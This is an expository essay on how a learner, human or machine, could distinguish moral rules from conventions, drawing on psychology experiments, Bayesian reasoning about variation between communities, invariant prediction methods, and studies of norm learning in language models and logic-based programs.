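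Royzman, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin drew a similar distinction in 2014. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they separated acts that are harmful in themselves from acts that do harm only because of existing rules, which a community could agree to change. One test is to ask whether torturing a puppy would still be harmful if everyone in the community thought it was OK. Driving on the left would stop being harmful only if people changed their behavior as well as their opinions. If everyone in Ohio decided that keeping left was fine but went on keeping right, a driver who kept left would still hit someone.

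Many people find this kind of comparison hard. Royzman, Landy and Goodwin gave participants a short test of whether they stop to reflect or go with the first answer that comes to mind. Those who reflected less were more likely to say that wearing pajamas to work would be wrong even in a culture where everyone had agreed to allow it. An interviewer may therefore record a rule as moral only because the interviewee has not imagined the change.

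A watcher who can make the comparison has some of the information that was missing when deciding whether to keep a rule in a new place. The predicted harm gives an estimate of C_drop, the loss from wrongly dropping the rule, that does not depend on the five seconds the Ohio driver lost by braking. The test also helps estimate *p*, the probability that the rule holds in the new place, which should be high for the rule about pedestrians. But for the side of the road, the test shows only that another community could have chosen the left without harming anyone, not that Britain did.

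### Queues, coats and rude gestures

The test works well for traffic rules because the alternative is obvious and a collision is bad under any rules. Most social rules don't meet both conditions as clearly.

Suppose five people are waiting at a counter where each customer takes two minutes, and a woman goes straight to the front. Each of the five waits two minutes longer than if she had gone to the back, so by the definition above she has harmed all of them. Now suppose everyone switches to the rule of a hospital emergency room, which treats the most urgent cases first. If she arrives with a stroke and goes ahead of five people with sprained ankles, they still wait longer because of her, so she still harms them. By this test, "don't go ahead of people who came first" is therefore a moral rule, although hardly anyone would say it was wrong to treat the stroke patient first.

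Adding up everyone's time gives a different answer. The woman at the counter saves ten minutes and the five others lose ten between them. The total wait is the same in any order, so by this measure jumping the queue does no harm. The five people resent losing a turn they were entitled to. If the watcher counts only that loss as harm, jumping the queue is harmful at the counter but not in the emergency room, which is what most people would say. But the entitlement comes from the rule of the queue, so the watcher would need to know the rule's status to measure the harm that was supposed to reveal it.

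Property raises the same difficulty. In the films that Yucel and colleagues showed, tearing up a drawing damaged someone's property only because a narrator had said whose drawing it was. Ownership rules also differ from place to place. In Sweden, for instance, anyone may pick wild berries in someone else's forest.

The test can give a clear answer for particular things, though. If a community shared all its coats, taking one would do no harm, because anyone who found it gone could put on another. Taking a diabetic's only insulin would endanger that person under any system of ownership. By this test, then, "don't take other people's things" is partly moral and partly conventional, and an observer would have to apply the test to each kind of thing separately.

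Whether a rule against insulting gestures is moral or conventional depends on how the observer words it. In Britain, holding up two fingers with the palm facing inward is an insult, while in Ohio it usually just means "two." If the British all began using it as a greeting, it would stop hurting anyone, so the rule against that gesture is a convention. But they would presumably find another gesture to express contempt, and it would hurt people too, so "Don't show contempt for people who have done nothing to deserve it" is a moral rule. A recording of a driver who keeps his fingers on the steering wheel is consistent with both rules.

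Even within one community, the same insult can do different amounts of harm. *Children's Judgments about Psychological Harm in Social Context* describes interviews with 72 children aged 6 to 11 about name-calling in a game. The researchers varied the speaker's intention, the result and the context of the game. Younger and older children differed in how they judged both the name-calling and the insulted child's reaction. If children of different ages disagree about when an insult is harmful, it is much harder for a program to predict hurt feelings than to predict collisions.

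### The widow who ate fish

Some harms exist only according to a community's own beliefs. In 1987 Richard Shweder, Manamohan Mahapatra and Joan Miller published a study of residents around an old Hindu temple in Bhubaneswar, India, and Americans living near the University of Chicago. They asked both groups about dozens of practices, including a widow eating fish two or three times a week and an eldest son getting a haircut and eating chicken the day after his father's death.

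The Americans saw nothing wrong with eating the fish or the chicken. The Indians considered both serious offenses, and Shweder and colleagues took their answers to further questions as evidence of a moral judgment. Since nobody seemed to suffer from either act, they concluded that Turiel had been wrong to tie morality to harm, justice and rights. Almost every rule in Bhubaneswar seemed to be moral.

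Turiel, Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig replied in the same year that the Indian participants did see harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the participants believed that fish was a "hot" food that would arouse the widow's sexual appetite. She might then have sex, which would offend her husband's spirit and cause great suffering. They also believed, as Shweder himself had reported earlier, that the father's soul would not receive salvation if the son ate chicken. On this reading, people in Chicago and Bhubaneswar agreed that hurting others is wrong but held different beliefs about what happens to the dead.

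Americans disagree with one another in the same way. Turiel and two colleagues found in 1991 that many high school and college students who opposed abortion cited harm to the unborn child. Many who objected to pornography also believed it was harmful.

The reply explains the widow's case well, and the beliefs it relies on were not invented to save the theory. But almost any prohibition comes with a story about what will happen to those who break it, and if every such story counts as harm, no observation could show that a moral rule is about something else. People may also believe the story because they already disapprove of the act. To find out, researchers would need to ask about harm separately, as Royzman and colleagues did with Bill's spitting. Researchers also dispute whether people still treat some acts as moral wrongs after agreeing that they hurt nobody. Shweder's evidence has another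 weakness, because one of the questions was whether the person should be stopped or punished. Turiel's school does not accept punishment as a sign of a moral rule, since people punish breaches of convention too.

The exchange leaves a watcher in Bhubaneswar with two ways to predict what happens if a widow eats fish. A watcher who used only what biologists know about fish would predict no harm and class the rule as a convention. If the watcher used the residents' beliefs instead, the prediction would be that the husband's spirit suffers. The spirit would suffer even if every widow in the city ate fish, so the watcher would class the rule as moral. Only the second prediction bears on how the residents treat the rule, which is what "moral rule" means here. But the watcher can't make that prediction from recordings of widows who don't eat fish, because the recordings don't show what the residents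 believe about the husband's spirit.

### Predicting effects and deciding who counts

To use harm as a cue, a learner needs a model of consequences that goes well beyond the demonstrations. People mostly obey the rule, so the recordings seldom show what happens when someone breaks it. The model must also predict what would happen if everyone followed a different rule, which nobody in the recordings has ever seen. Geometry and mechanics are enough to predict this for traffic rules, but for a gesture or a place in a queue, the model must predict how people's feelings and expectations would change along with the custom.

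Slow or hidden effects are easy to miss. An observer looking for harm in Köster and colleagues' simulated berry field would not notice the slow poison, and would put the taboo on the poisonous berry in the same category as the taboo on the harmless one.

The learner also has to decide whose welfare to include, and how much weight to give each person or animal. One way to write the total is

total harm = Σ *w*ᵢ × (harm to *i*)

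where *w*ᵢ is the weight of individual *i*. A program that gives animals a weight of zero will find nothing harmful in another of Shweder's cases, in which a man walks up to a sleeping dog and kicks it. Both the Indian and the American participants judged this to be a moral wrong.

Rhodes and Chalik (2013) found that children thought it wrong to harm a member of one's own group whatever the rules said, but thought harming a member of another group was wrong only if a rule forbade it. The children treated the same harm as a moral wrong when the victim belonged to the same group, and as closer to a breach of convention when the victim did not. Yucel and colleagues, however, cite research in which three-year-olds enforced moral rules on insiders and outsiders alike, but enforced conventional rules only on members of their own group.

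An engineer could try to estimate how much weight people give to others' welfare from what they give up to avoid hurting them. Ohio drivers brake for deer as well as pedestrians, but a deer can come through the windshield, so the braking does not show how much drivers care about the deer.

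## Variation between communities as evidence that a rule is a convention

An observer who can't predict what harm an act will do can look at how other communities treat it. A rule that differs from place to place looks like a convention, while one that every community shares looks like more than a convention. For example, drivers in Ohio, Kenya and Japan all brake for pedestrians, but drivers in Ohio keep right and those in Kenya and Japan keep left.

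How much more depends on how easily the communities could have agreed by chance. Suppose a convention could take *m* forms, all equally likely, and *k* communities each settled on one independently. The chance that all of them settled on one particular form is (1/*m*)^*k*. They could have agreed on any of the *m* forms, so the chance that they agree at all is *m* × (1/*m*)^*k*, which equals 1/*m*^(*k*−1). If the rule is universal and every community follows it, they are certain to agree. The likelihood ratio is therefore

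P(all agree | universal) / P(all agree | convention) = *m*^(*k*−1)

With one community the ratio is *m*^0, or 1, so watching only Ohio leaves the odds where they were.

For the side of the road, *m* is 2. A watcher who starts at 50:50 and finds that the United States, France, Germany, China and Brazil all keep right gets a ratio of 2^4, or 16. The watcher is now 94% sure that keeping right is a universal rule, but it isn't. About two thirds of countries keep right, so it is easy to pick five that do.

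A single exception is stronger evidence than several agreements. If a country has a 1% chance of departing from a universal rule, finding that Britain drives on the left would turn odds of 16 to 1 for a universal rule into about 3 to 1 against it. Finding a second country that drives on the left and has no connection to Britain would raise the odds against a universal rule to more than 150 to 1.

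### Five countries and one empire

Now suppose the watcher visits Australia, New Zealand, India, Kenya and Jamaica, and finds that all five keep left. All five took the rule from Britain, and they would have ended up on the same side as each other whichever side Britain had used. The right value of *k* is the number of independent choices, which is 1, so the odds stay at 50:50. Counting each country separately would wrongly give 16 again.

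Most real cases lie in between. Suppose one community chooses first, and each of four others copies it with probability 80% and otherwise tosses a coin. Each of the four then matches the first with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.9. All four match about 66% of the time, so their agreement raises the odds to only 1.5 to 1. Neighboring countries also have a reason to match, because cars cross the border. To judge how strongly agreement counts as evidence, the watcher therefore needs some of the communities' history as well as recordings of traffic.

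### What people conclude from agreement

People seem to make a similar inference without any formula. *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023) repeats an example from Nichols, who ran the experiments about spitting at dinner. An Australian child learns that July is a winter month and may at first suppose that this is true everywhere. Then the child hears people in films talk about July as summer, and the best explanation is that both sides are right about their own hemisphere. Nichols thinks people treat "Don't marry your cousin" the same way because they know that others disagree about it, whereas hardly anyone disputes that stealing is wrong.

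Experiments support part of this. Ayars and Nichols (2020), in *Rational learners and metaethics*, found that people use consensus to judge whether a claim is universally true or true only relative to something. Sytsma, Muldoon and Nichols explain in *The Meta-Wisdom of Crowds* that people are more likely to treat a moral claim as universal when they hear that the vast majority agree about it, rather than a bare majority. Ayars and Nichols report that people who gave up on universal truth still regarded very unusual positions as mistaken. Similarly, someone who learns that half the world calls July summer and half calls it winter can still reject the view of the few who call it fall.

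Heiphetz and Young (2016) found a related pattern in preschoolers and adults, who were more likely to say that only one person could be right when a dispute was about a widely shared moral belief, such as whether it is better to share with someone or pull their hair, than when it was about whether it is better to help with a project or make cookies. Pulling hair also hurts, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of agreement. Telling people how many others agree, as Ayars and Nichols did, is a better test. Moss et al. (2025) list other influences on these judgments, including social distance and whether the issue is controversial.

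The five former colonies show the danger of treating consensus as evidence, and individuals copy each other too. Becklloyd and Sytsma (2019), in *Simulating Metaethics*, argue that consensus is evidence only if people formed their beliefs largely independently. But someone who sees a strong consensus, concludes that the matter has one right answer and adopts the majority's view does not provide independent evidence for the next person.

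Sytsma and colleagues simulated populations of 1,000 people who each held one of two opinions and periodically checked the opinions of a few others. Those who believed that the question had a single right answer switched sides when they estimated that at least 70% disagreed with them. Those who thought the answer was relative did not switch unless a near-unanimous majority first persuaded them that there was one right answer. When everyone started out believing in a single answer, the population quickly became unanimous unless opinion was almost evenly split at the start. When everyone started as a relativist, populations with a larger initial majority could still agree, but those nearer an even split stayed divided throughout. In these populations, agreement resulted from the belief that the answer was universal, so an outsider who cited the agreement as evidence for that belief would be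 arguing in a circle.

### Ribbons on an island

The driving-side calculation assumed that the watcher sees several communities. But a learner may see only people from one group get into trouble, and has to guess whether the rule covers anyone else. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, studied how people make this guess. They call a rule parochial if it applies only to some groups and inclusive if it applies to everyone. The Mbuti of central Africa, for example, thought it wrong to steal from each other but fine to steal from villagers.

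The researchers showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants, some called Hibbles and the rest Glerks. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. A video showed four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, each labeled "This is against the rule." That group made up 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the island's population. Participants then judged other islanders with and without ribbons, judged a purple, spiky visitor called a Zorg, and stated the rule in their own words. They repeated the task with hats.

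If the rule covers everyone, it would be a strange coincidence for all four offenders to come from a small minority. To measure the coincidence, Partington and colleagues used a Bayesian model in which each example has a probability of 1/size under a given hypothesis, where size is the share of the population that the hypothesis covers. With *n* examples from a group that makes up a share β of the island,

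P(examples | parochial) / P(examples | inclusive) = (1/β)^*n*

Four offenders from a 20% minority give odds of 5^4, or 625 to 1, in favor of a parochial rule, while four from an 80% majority give only about 2.4 to 1. The table compares the model's predictions for a learner who starts at 50:50 with how often participants applied the rule to a ribbon-wearer from outside the group they had seen.

| Offenders' group as a share of the island | Model | Adults | Children |
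|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 1% | 28% | 52% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | not tested |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 55% |
| 100% | 50% | 70% | not tested |

As predicted, adults were less willing to extend the rule when the offenders came from a small group. Among those who stated a rule in their own words, 30% in the 20% condition gave an inclusive one such as "No hats allowed," compared with 78% in the 100% condition.

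The 120 children were between five and eight years old. The seven- and eight-year-olds behaved much like the adults. When the offenders came from a minority, they applied the rule to the other group and the visitor as well in 24% of usable trials, and when the offenders came from a majority, in 55%. For five- and six-year-olds the figures were 62% and 58%, so the size of the group made almost no difference to their judgments. (Some of them did take it into account when they explained the rule in their own words.)

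Adults and children both extended the rule more often than the model predicted. Partington and colleagues take this as a sign that people start out expecting rules to be inclusive. A learner needs some such expectation to conclude from one group's examples that a rule applies to everyone. If the general rule and the rule covering only that group start out equally likely, the examples always favor the narrower one.

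But no single starting expectation fits the adults' answers. If the share of adults who extended the rule reflects how probable each of them thought the inclusive rule was, the model would need starting odds of about 240 to 1 in favor of inclusive rules to match the 20% condition, but only about 2 to 1 to match the 80% condition. The adults evidently noticed the size of the groups but gave it far less weight than the formula does.

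The results count against the view, held by some psychologists, that children automatically assume a group's habits are rules for that group alone. *Is children's norm learning rational?* (2021), by the same researchers, also counts against it. The paper pooled 40 results from 1,369 children aged 4 to 13 and found that the children's conclusions either fitted their evidence or leaned toward applying new rules to everyone.

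Partington and colleagues caution that they used neutral rules about ribbons and hats, and that learners may have different expectations about rules with moral content. A parochial rule, one that applies only to some people, also need not be a convention. For example, only cashiers may take money from the register, and this could be equally true in Britain and Ohio. The experiment varied which people on one island the rule applied to, but not whether another island might have a different rule.

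### How the watcher found the examples

The ratio of 625 to 1 depends on the learner assuming that the video's makers chose the offenders at random from everyone who breaks the rule. *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2020), an earlier report on the adults, states this assumption explicitly and borrows an illustration with dice. Someone rolls 1, 1, 3, 2, 1, 2, 4, 1, using either a four-sided or a ten-sided die. These rolls are about 1,500 times as likely with the four-sided die.

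Now suppose the person rolling throws again, without mentioning it, whenever a number above four comes up. The ten-sided die would then be just as likely as the four-sided die to produce a list of ones, twos, threes and fours. The list is the same as before, but it is no longer evidence of which die was rolled.

The same applies to the island. If the video would have shown only Glerks whatever the rule was, seeing four Glerk offenders is no evidence about Hibbles. The researchers deliberately chose all four from one group. Participants who suspected this had good reason to give less weight to the group's size, which may explain part of the gap between their answers and the model's.

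Every driver fined for keeping left in the Ohio recordings is in Ohio, because a camera there could not have recorded anyone in Britain or anywhere else. If a learning program treated the fines as a random sample from the whole world, each one would raise the probability it assigned to the rule applying only in Ohio. That conclusion would be wrong, since drivers in Indiana must keep right too. The same reasoning would also imply that only drivers in Ohio must brake for pedestrians.

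Bad sampling can also hide variation. If an engineer collects recordings only from cars with the steering wheel on the left, almost every country in the sample will drive on the right, because countries that drive on the left mostly use cars with the wheel on the right. Adding more countries sampled this way would raise *k* in the formula without adding any evidence.

### Whom three-year-olds correct

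How locals treat outsiders may also show who they think a rule applies to. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2012), in *Young children enforce social norms selectively depending on the violator's group affiliation*, tested this with 64 three-year-olds in Germany. The child, an experimenter and a puppet called Max wore bracelets of the same color and called themselves "Daxos." Another puppet, Henri, wore a different bracelet, spoke with a French accent and was a "Fendi" from far away.

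In some sessions, the experimenter showed the child a game, such as pushing a block across a board into a gutter with a suction cup. One of the puppets then tipped the board so that the block slid in. In other sessions, the experimenter made something, such as a drawing or a clay face, and the puppet tore it apart. The experimenter had turned away each time, so only the child could object.

Each child saw four breaches of one kind by one puppet. On average, the children protested at 1.81 of the four when Max played the game wrongly, and at 0.56 when Henri did. When the puppet destroyed the experimenter's work, the averages were 1.81 for Max and 1.75 for Henri. The children corrected both puppets equally often for practical mistakes, such as pushing on a music box instead of turning its crank, so they weren't simply shy of Henri.

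The experimenter had introduced the games by saying "We do it like this!", and the children may have thought that "we" excluded Henri. Schmidt and colleagues therefore repeated the games with 32 other children, dropping the phrase and giving the outsider a native accent. The result was similar, with 2.06 protests for the insider and 0.75 for the outsider. However, *Children's Third-Party Punishment of Unfairness in Outgroups* notes that in some research children punished outsiders more harshly than members of their own group.

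How locals treat visitors gives an observer evidence that compliance alone can't, without a trip to another community. If locals let visitors ignore a rule but object when the same visitors hurt someone, they probably think the first rule is only for people like themselves. This test works for rules that apply to members of a group, such as how Daxos play a game or who says grace before dinner. It fails for rules that apply to everyone in a place. Ohioans would honk at a British tourist driving on the left as loudly as at anyone else, even though driving on the right is a convention.

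The children's equal treatment of the two puppets is also weak evidence of how widely they thought protection extended, because the victim was always a fellow Daxo. Rhodes and Chalik found that children excuse some harm to outsiders when no rule forbids it, which suggests that fewer children might have defended Henri's own drawings.

### Keeping what holds in every environment

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) describes a general statistical method for using differences between settings to identify causes. The method relies on the idea that the relation between a cause and its effect should stay the same when other things change. Given data from several environments, it tests every set of possible predictors and keeps those that predict the outcome in the same way in every environment. A predictor that works in one environment and fails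 in another was probably only correlated with the cause.

Suppose the watcher wants to predict when other drivers honk angrily. The percentages here are invented:

| What a driver does | Chance of a honk in Ohio | Chance of a honk in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Drives on the left | 90% | 1% |
| Speeds toward a pedestrian | 90% | 90% |
| Drives on the side the law forbids | 90% | 90% |

The method rejects "drives on the left" because its relation to honking changes between the countries. It keeps "speeds toward a pedestrian," as it should, but it also keeps "drives on the side the law forbids," which describes a convention. Once the description includes the law, the convention's relation to honking is as invariant as the moral rule's.

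The method also can't determine whether people object to speeding at pedestrians because it is dangerous or because it is illegal, since in Ohio and Britain it is both. "Endangers someone" and "breaks the law" are each enough to predict the honking in both places. To avoid false discoveries, Peters and colleagues accept only predictors that appear in every set that passes the test. These two sets share no predictors, so the method would identify no cause for this rule, which is correct given the data.

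Several conditions have to hold before invariance is a guide to causes:

- The environments must differ in relevant ways. If they are all identical, every regularity is the same in all of them, and many sets of predictors pass.
- The change of environment must not act directly on the outcome. If the British were simply more reluctant to honk, even the rule about pedestrians would look local.
- In the basic version, no unrecorded factor may influence the outcome along with its predictors. Police nearby, for example, could make people both drive and honk differently.

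*Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) applies the idea to inverse reinforcement learning. It treats each expert, or group of experts, as an environment and assumes that they all pursue the same task but have some personal preferences. Pooling everyone's recordings may build those preferences into the learned reward. The method therefore adds a penalty that favors a reward under which the same acts count as expert behavior for everyone. Programs trained on the resulting rewards did better when the researchers changed the task's dynamics.

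Removing what differs between experts is useful when the differences are quirks. But if the experts are an Ohioan and a Briton, the program would also remove their preferences for the right and left lanes. It might then brake for pedestrians in any country but have no preference about which side of the road to use. A driver still has to follow the local convention, so an engineer would do better to keep what varies and label it by country than to discard it.

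Invariant risk minimization, a related approach that Martin Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains a program to find features for which the same predictor works best in every training environment. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) shows that, in a simple linear setting, the method finds the right predictor only if there are more training environments than dimensions along which the misleading features vary. With fewer, a predictor that uses only misleading features can do better in training than the right one. In non-linear settings, the method fails unless the training environments come close to covering all the possible ones.

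An observer who had seen only Ohio and Britain, which both post speed limits in miles per hour, would wrongly conclude that this rule holds everywhere. Observing France, which uses kilometers per hour, would correct the mistake. But there are only about 200 countries, many of which copied each other, and they have far more than 200 customs, so some conventions may be common to all of them.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) identifies a further problem. Several predictors can be truly invariant, and the one that does best in training may do badly in a new environment. "Avoid what the law forbids" might predict Ohio and British driving slightly better than "avoid hurting people," because it also covers parking. But in a country whose laws let drivers ignore pedestrians, the legal rule would be much worse to follow.

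### Changing sides by decree

Comparing one country before and after an overnight rule change is cleaner than comparing Ohio with Britain, because the people and the roads stay the same. Early on September 3, 1967, Swedish drivers switched from the left side of the road to the right. On September 7, 2009, drivers in Samoa switched from right to left, partly so that people could import cheaper used cars from Australia and New Zealand.

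If Swedes had thought that keeping left was right whatever the law said, and had obeyed that rule 99% of the time, the chance of seeing even ten drivers in a row keep right the day after the law changed would be 1 in 10^20. We can therefore learn from a few minutes of traffic after the change that Swedes didn't think this, which we couldn't have learned from decades of traffic before it. Swedes followed the new rule even though about 83% of voters in a 1955 referendum had wanted to stay on the left.

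The change in Sweden doesn't separate the two accounts of convention introduced at the beginning, though. Turiel's account emphasizes that the authorities changed the rule, while Lewis's emphasizes that everyone expected everyone else to change sides, and in Sweden both happened within the same few minutes. A driver alone on a country road that morning would have been a better test, because the new rule applied there but there was no other traffic to coordinate with.

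The change also doesn't show whether the rule against hitting pedestrians depends on the law. Swedish drivers braked for pedestrians both before and after September 3, but the law required them to do so throughout. Governments seldom repeal such rules, so an observer will find many natural experiments about conventions and very few about the rules that matter most.

Sometimes, however, a government does order people to do what they consider wrong. In 1850 the United States Congress required citizens, even in free states, to help return people who had escaped from slavery. Eight years later, slave catchers seized John Price in Oberlin, Ohio, and a crowd from the town freed him and helped him escape to Canada. A grand jury indicted 37 of the rescuers. Their behavior is good evidence that they considered returning Price wrong regardless of what Congress decided.

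People who defy a decree may be following a moral rule, but they may also be keeping a habit. In 1793 the revolutionary government in France replaced the seven-day week with a ten-day one. Many people went on resting on Sundays, and France had abandoned the new calendar by 1806. Some kept Sunday as a religious duty, but the seven-day week is also a convention that people were used to. Compliance is ambiguous too. Many Northerners complied with the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, which carried a fine of up to $1,000, so their compliance doesn't show that they thought it right to send people back to slavery.

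### Slavery and the seven-day week

The case of John Price illustrates the most serious objection to using variation as evidence. In 1858, slavery was legal in Kentucky and illegal across the river in Ohio. It had existed in some societies but not others for thousands of years. An observer who took such variation as evidence of convention would class the rule against slavery as a convention, like the rule about which side of the road to drive on.

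The formula's mistake is that its first hypothesis combines two claims, that a rule is universal and that every community follows it. Differences between communities count against the combination, but they don't show which claim is false. If the British keep left, that might mean that there is no universal rule about sides, or that the British are breaking it. The recordings don't rule out the second possibility. We dismiss it only because we already know that either side works equally well.

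Philosophers make a similar point about moral relativism, the view that moral claims are true only relative to a community or standard. In LibreTexts' *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, David Velleman observes that people live by incompatible norms and that nobody has shown any one set to be universally valid, but he adds that this does not prove that there is no universally valid morality. Hopster (2020) discusses a reverse argument, Michael Huemer's claim that if societies' moral attitudes are converging, this supports moral realism, the view that there are moral truths whatever anyone believes.

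Agreement between communities is no safer as evidence than disagreement. An observer who toured Egypt, Greece, Rome and China two thousand years ago would have found slavery in all of them, and might have concluded that a universal rule permits it. Some clear conventions are also nearly universal. Almost every country now uses a seven-day week, mostly because countries copied it from one another. Counting in tens is also very common, partly because people have ten fingers. If 90% of communities would choose tens without any contact, five independent communities would all make the same choice about 59% of the time. Their agreement would then raise the odds in favor of a universal rule by a factor of only 1.7, compared with 16 if two forms were equally likely.

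May has a related worry about Nichols's account of moral learning. The learner's evidence is mainly what parents or society treat as violations, and this "isn't necessarily a good guide to ethics." May doubts, for instance, that Americans became more accepting of gay people because they received better samples of the rules. May thinks a larger cause was that people had children, friends and colleagues who came out, and noticed that they could not respect one couple's relationship and condemn others just like it.

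Variation in practice also doesn't show whether a rule is moral in the sense used here, which is that people *treat* it as holding everywhere, whether or not they are right. Abolitionists in Ohio thought slavery was wrong in Kentucky too, and many slaveholders thought their defense of it was valid for everyone. The two states had different rules, but people in both treated their own as universal.

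To infer convention from variation, the watcher therefore also has to assume that the communities accept each other's rules as proper for the places where they apply. Lewis's definition suggests one way to check this assumption. Nearly everyone on a road wants all drivers to use the same side, and would be content with the other side if everyone else used it. Enslaved people had no such common interest with their owners. A watcher who counted only the practices of those who made the rules would leave out the people with the strongest reasons to reject the rules.

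Watching whether travelers adopt the local rule doesn't settle whether they regard it as a convention. British drivers who leave the ferry at Calais move to the right, while an abolitionist who moved from Ohio to Kentucky would not have started buying slaves. But the British drivers would also have to keep right if they thought the French had chosen the wrong side, because they would otherwise risk a collision.

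## What questions and written text add to observed behavior

An observer could ask a British driver at Calais whether she thinks the French rule is as good as her own.

Researchers can use Turiel's interview questions to collect data about any rule. The Ohio recordings covered only one row of the earlier table, where Ohio law requires keeping right. "Would it be wrong to keep left if the law changed and everyone else kept left?" is about the second row, and "Would it be wrong to keep left in Britain?" is about the third. The "everywhere" rule and the "local" rule disagree in both rows, so an answer can change the odds between them.

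Suppose a person's answer matches how she really treats the rule 90% of the time. The watcher starts at 50:50, asks the first question, and hears that keeping left would then be fine. The chance of this answer is 90% if she treats keeping right as authority-dependent and 10% if she doesn't, so

odds afterwards = (1/1) × (0.9/0.1) = 9/1

One answer raised the probability that she treats the rule as a convention from 50% to 90%, whereas recordings of a million drivers did not change it.

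Under the losses assumed earlier, a traveler at Heathrow who thinks either side of the road is equally likely to be correct has an expected loss of 500,000 units. One answer that is right 90% of the time reduces this to 100,000. Questions about pedestrians help much less. If a local claimed that nobody here minds drivers hitting people, a traveler who started at 50:50 would still see a 10% chance that the rule against it holds, far above the one-in-a-million threshold for keeping the rule. It would take seven independent answers like this to bring the chance below that threshold, and a sensible traveler would be more likely to doubt the people answering than to drop the rule.

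### What an answer can get wrong

Asking more people helps only if they make their mistakes independently. Two independent answers that agree would raise the odds to 81 to 1. But if everyone answers sincerely and the wording misleads all of them in the same way one time in ten, a thousand identical answers provide no more evidence than one, and the watcher stays 90% confident. Asking a second question with different wording would help more than asking the other 999 people the first one.

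An interviewer can easily write a misleading question. If she asks an Ohio driver whether he could keep left if a police officer allowed it, he will probably say no, because the oncoming cars would still be on that side. The interviewer might then mistakenly class keeping right as a moral rule. To avoid this, she has to ask about a change that everyone knows about and follows.

Mentioning the law can also change how people judge an act, even if the rule against it doesn't depend on authority. PsyPost's *Breaking the law makes people seem less moral* describes experiments in which people judged acts in fictitious countries, such as burning a national flag or abandoning a shopping cart. People thought less of someone who did the same act when the researchers described it as illegal rather than "not illegal." But someone can think slightly worse of a flag burner for breaking the law and still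 object to flag burning where it is legal. The watcher therefore needs to ask whether people would still consider the act wrong if it were legal, not just whether they would consider it less bad.

People also answer from their own community's point of view. An Ohio driver who has never heard that the British keep left may say that keeping left is wrong in Britain. Her answer is good evidence of how she treats the rule but poor evidence of what the British do. For the widow in Bhubaneswar, local opinion is what the watcher needs. Asked why she shouldn't eat fish, people there would mention her husband's spirit, a reason that no recording of her meals could show.

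### What writers tell a language model

In the text that a language model learns from, people often answer Turiel's questions without being asked. They write that something "would be wrong even if it were legal," or that "it's just how we do things here." They also explain their reasons and argue about exceptions. Guidebook writers warn Americans that the British drive on the left, and historians describe the morning Sweden changed sides of the road. A model trained on this text has evidence about all three rows of the table before it processes any recordings of traffic.

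Sentences can also separate how common a behavior is from whether it is allowed, which are hard to tell apart by watching people. Olson and Forbus (2021), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, built a program that turns sentences into records with four slots: the behavior, the context, how common the behavior is, and whether it is required, optional or forbidden. "People never eat on the bus" fills the third slot, while "You should not eat on the bus" fills the fourth. The program needs both slots because people often do what they condemn, such as cheating.

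Olson and Forbus describe a child on a first visit to the restaurant Texas Roadhouse who sees another child throw peanut shells on the floor while nobody objects. The newcomer can't tell whether customers have to do this or are merely allowed to, but a waiter would settle the question in one sentence.

The program cannot record who made a rule or who could repeal it. If a sentence names no location, the program files the rule under the most general location it has, so it would store "You should keep right," spoken in Ohio, as a rule for everywhere. People often leave out "in this country" because their listeners already know where they are. Text from a single community, like recordings from that community, can therefore fail to show whether a rule applies elsewhere.

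A model also can't rely on the word "moral" to identify moral norms. Leibo and colleagues point out that people sometimes call a norm moral to claim that it is very important and should take precedence over others. Someone who writes that it is immoral to leave a shopping cart in a parking space may mean only that people should really stop doing it. Leibo and colleagues also think some moral norms are implicit, and that the people who hold them can't put them into words. A model's training text would rarely state those norms.

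Local opinion affects text too. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compares how models rate the acceptability of the same behavior when asked in nine languages. In ambiguous stories about the state taking people's money and about betrayal within organizations, the ratings were markedly harsher in Danish and Japanese than in Hindi and Bengali. The paper calls this breakdown exploratory, but the result suggests that someone who questions a model in one language may get the opinion of the people who write in that language. The language models tested on Iranian manners likewise did much better when the questions were in Persian.

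### Tests of moral judgment that leave out rule status

Language models have plenty of evidence about which rules an authority could change, but nobody appears to have published a sound test of whether they treat moral rules as independent of authority and conventions as changeable. Asking a chatbot about hitting and pajamas would prove little, because researchers have been publishing those examples, with the expected answers, since the 1970s. A model could repeat the answers without being able to classify an unfamiliar rule.

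The nearest thing to a direct test used a program that reasons with logical rules, not a language model. Olson had proposed Turiel's task as a test for machines because it checks, in effect, how they would judge if the data were different. *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms* (Olson and Forbus, 2023) put this into practice. It took 109 different misdeeds from psychologists' studies, 34 moral and 75 conventional, and reversed every judgment in the training data. In this "Inverted World," people must hit each other, talk back to teachers and eat with their fingers.

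One version of the program had only this training, while the other also had five principles that the researchers had written in advance. Four forbid harming others, treating them unfairly, restricting their freedom and blocking their access to resources, and the fifth requires helping. If the program can show that an act falls under a principle, the principle overrides anything it has learned. For example, its background knowledge includes that a dog is an agent and that kicking an agent harms it, so no amount of training can make the program classify kicking dogs as good.

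| Version of the program | Moral cases where it resisted the reversed training | Conventional cases where it accepted the reversed training |
|---|---|---|
| Without principles | 0 of 34 | 75 of 75 |
| With principles | 28 of 34 | 74 of 75 |

The version with principles got all 27 moral prohibitions right but only one of the seven duties to do something, such as helping an injured person, because a general duty to help doesn't determine when to help or how much. The program also rejected one convention because it linked talking back to a teacher with harm.

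The first row of the table fits the argument about one community, since a program that relies only on its neighbors' judgments accepts every reversal. The second row shows that a program can separate the two kinds of rule when people have already specified what morality is about, but not that a program could work this out itself. Where psychologists disagreed about an item, Olson and Forbus labeled it to fit their own principles, and they added missing concepts to the program's knowledge by hand. Reversing everyone's judgments is also a larger change than having one authority give permission, so the experiment doesn't separate authority-dependence from generalizability. In *A Formal Theory of Norms*, Olson later developed a broader formal method for safely adopting norms from other agents.

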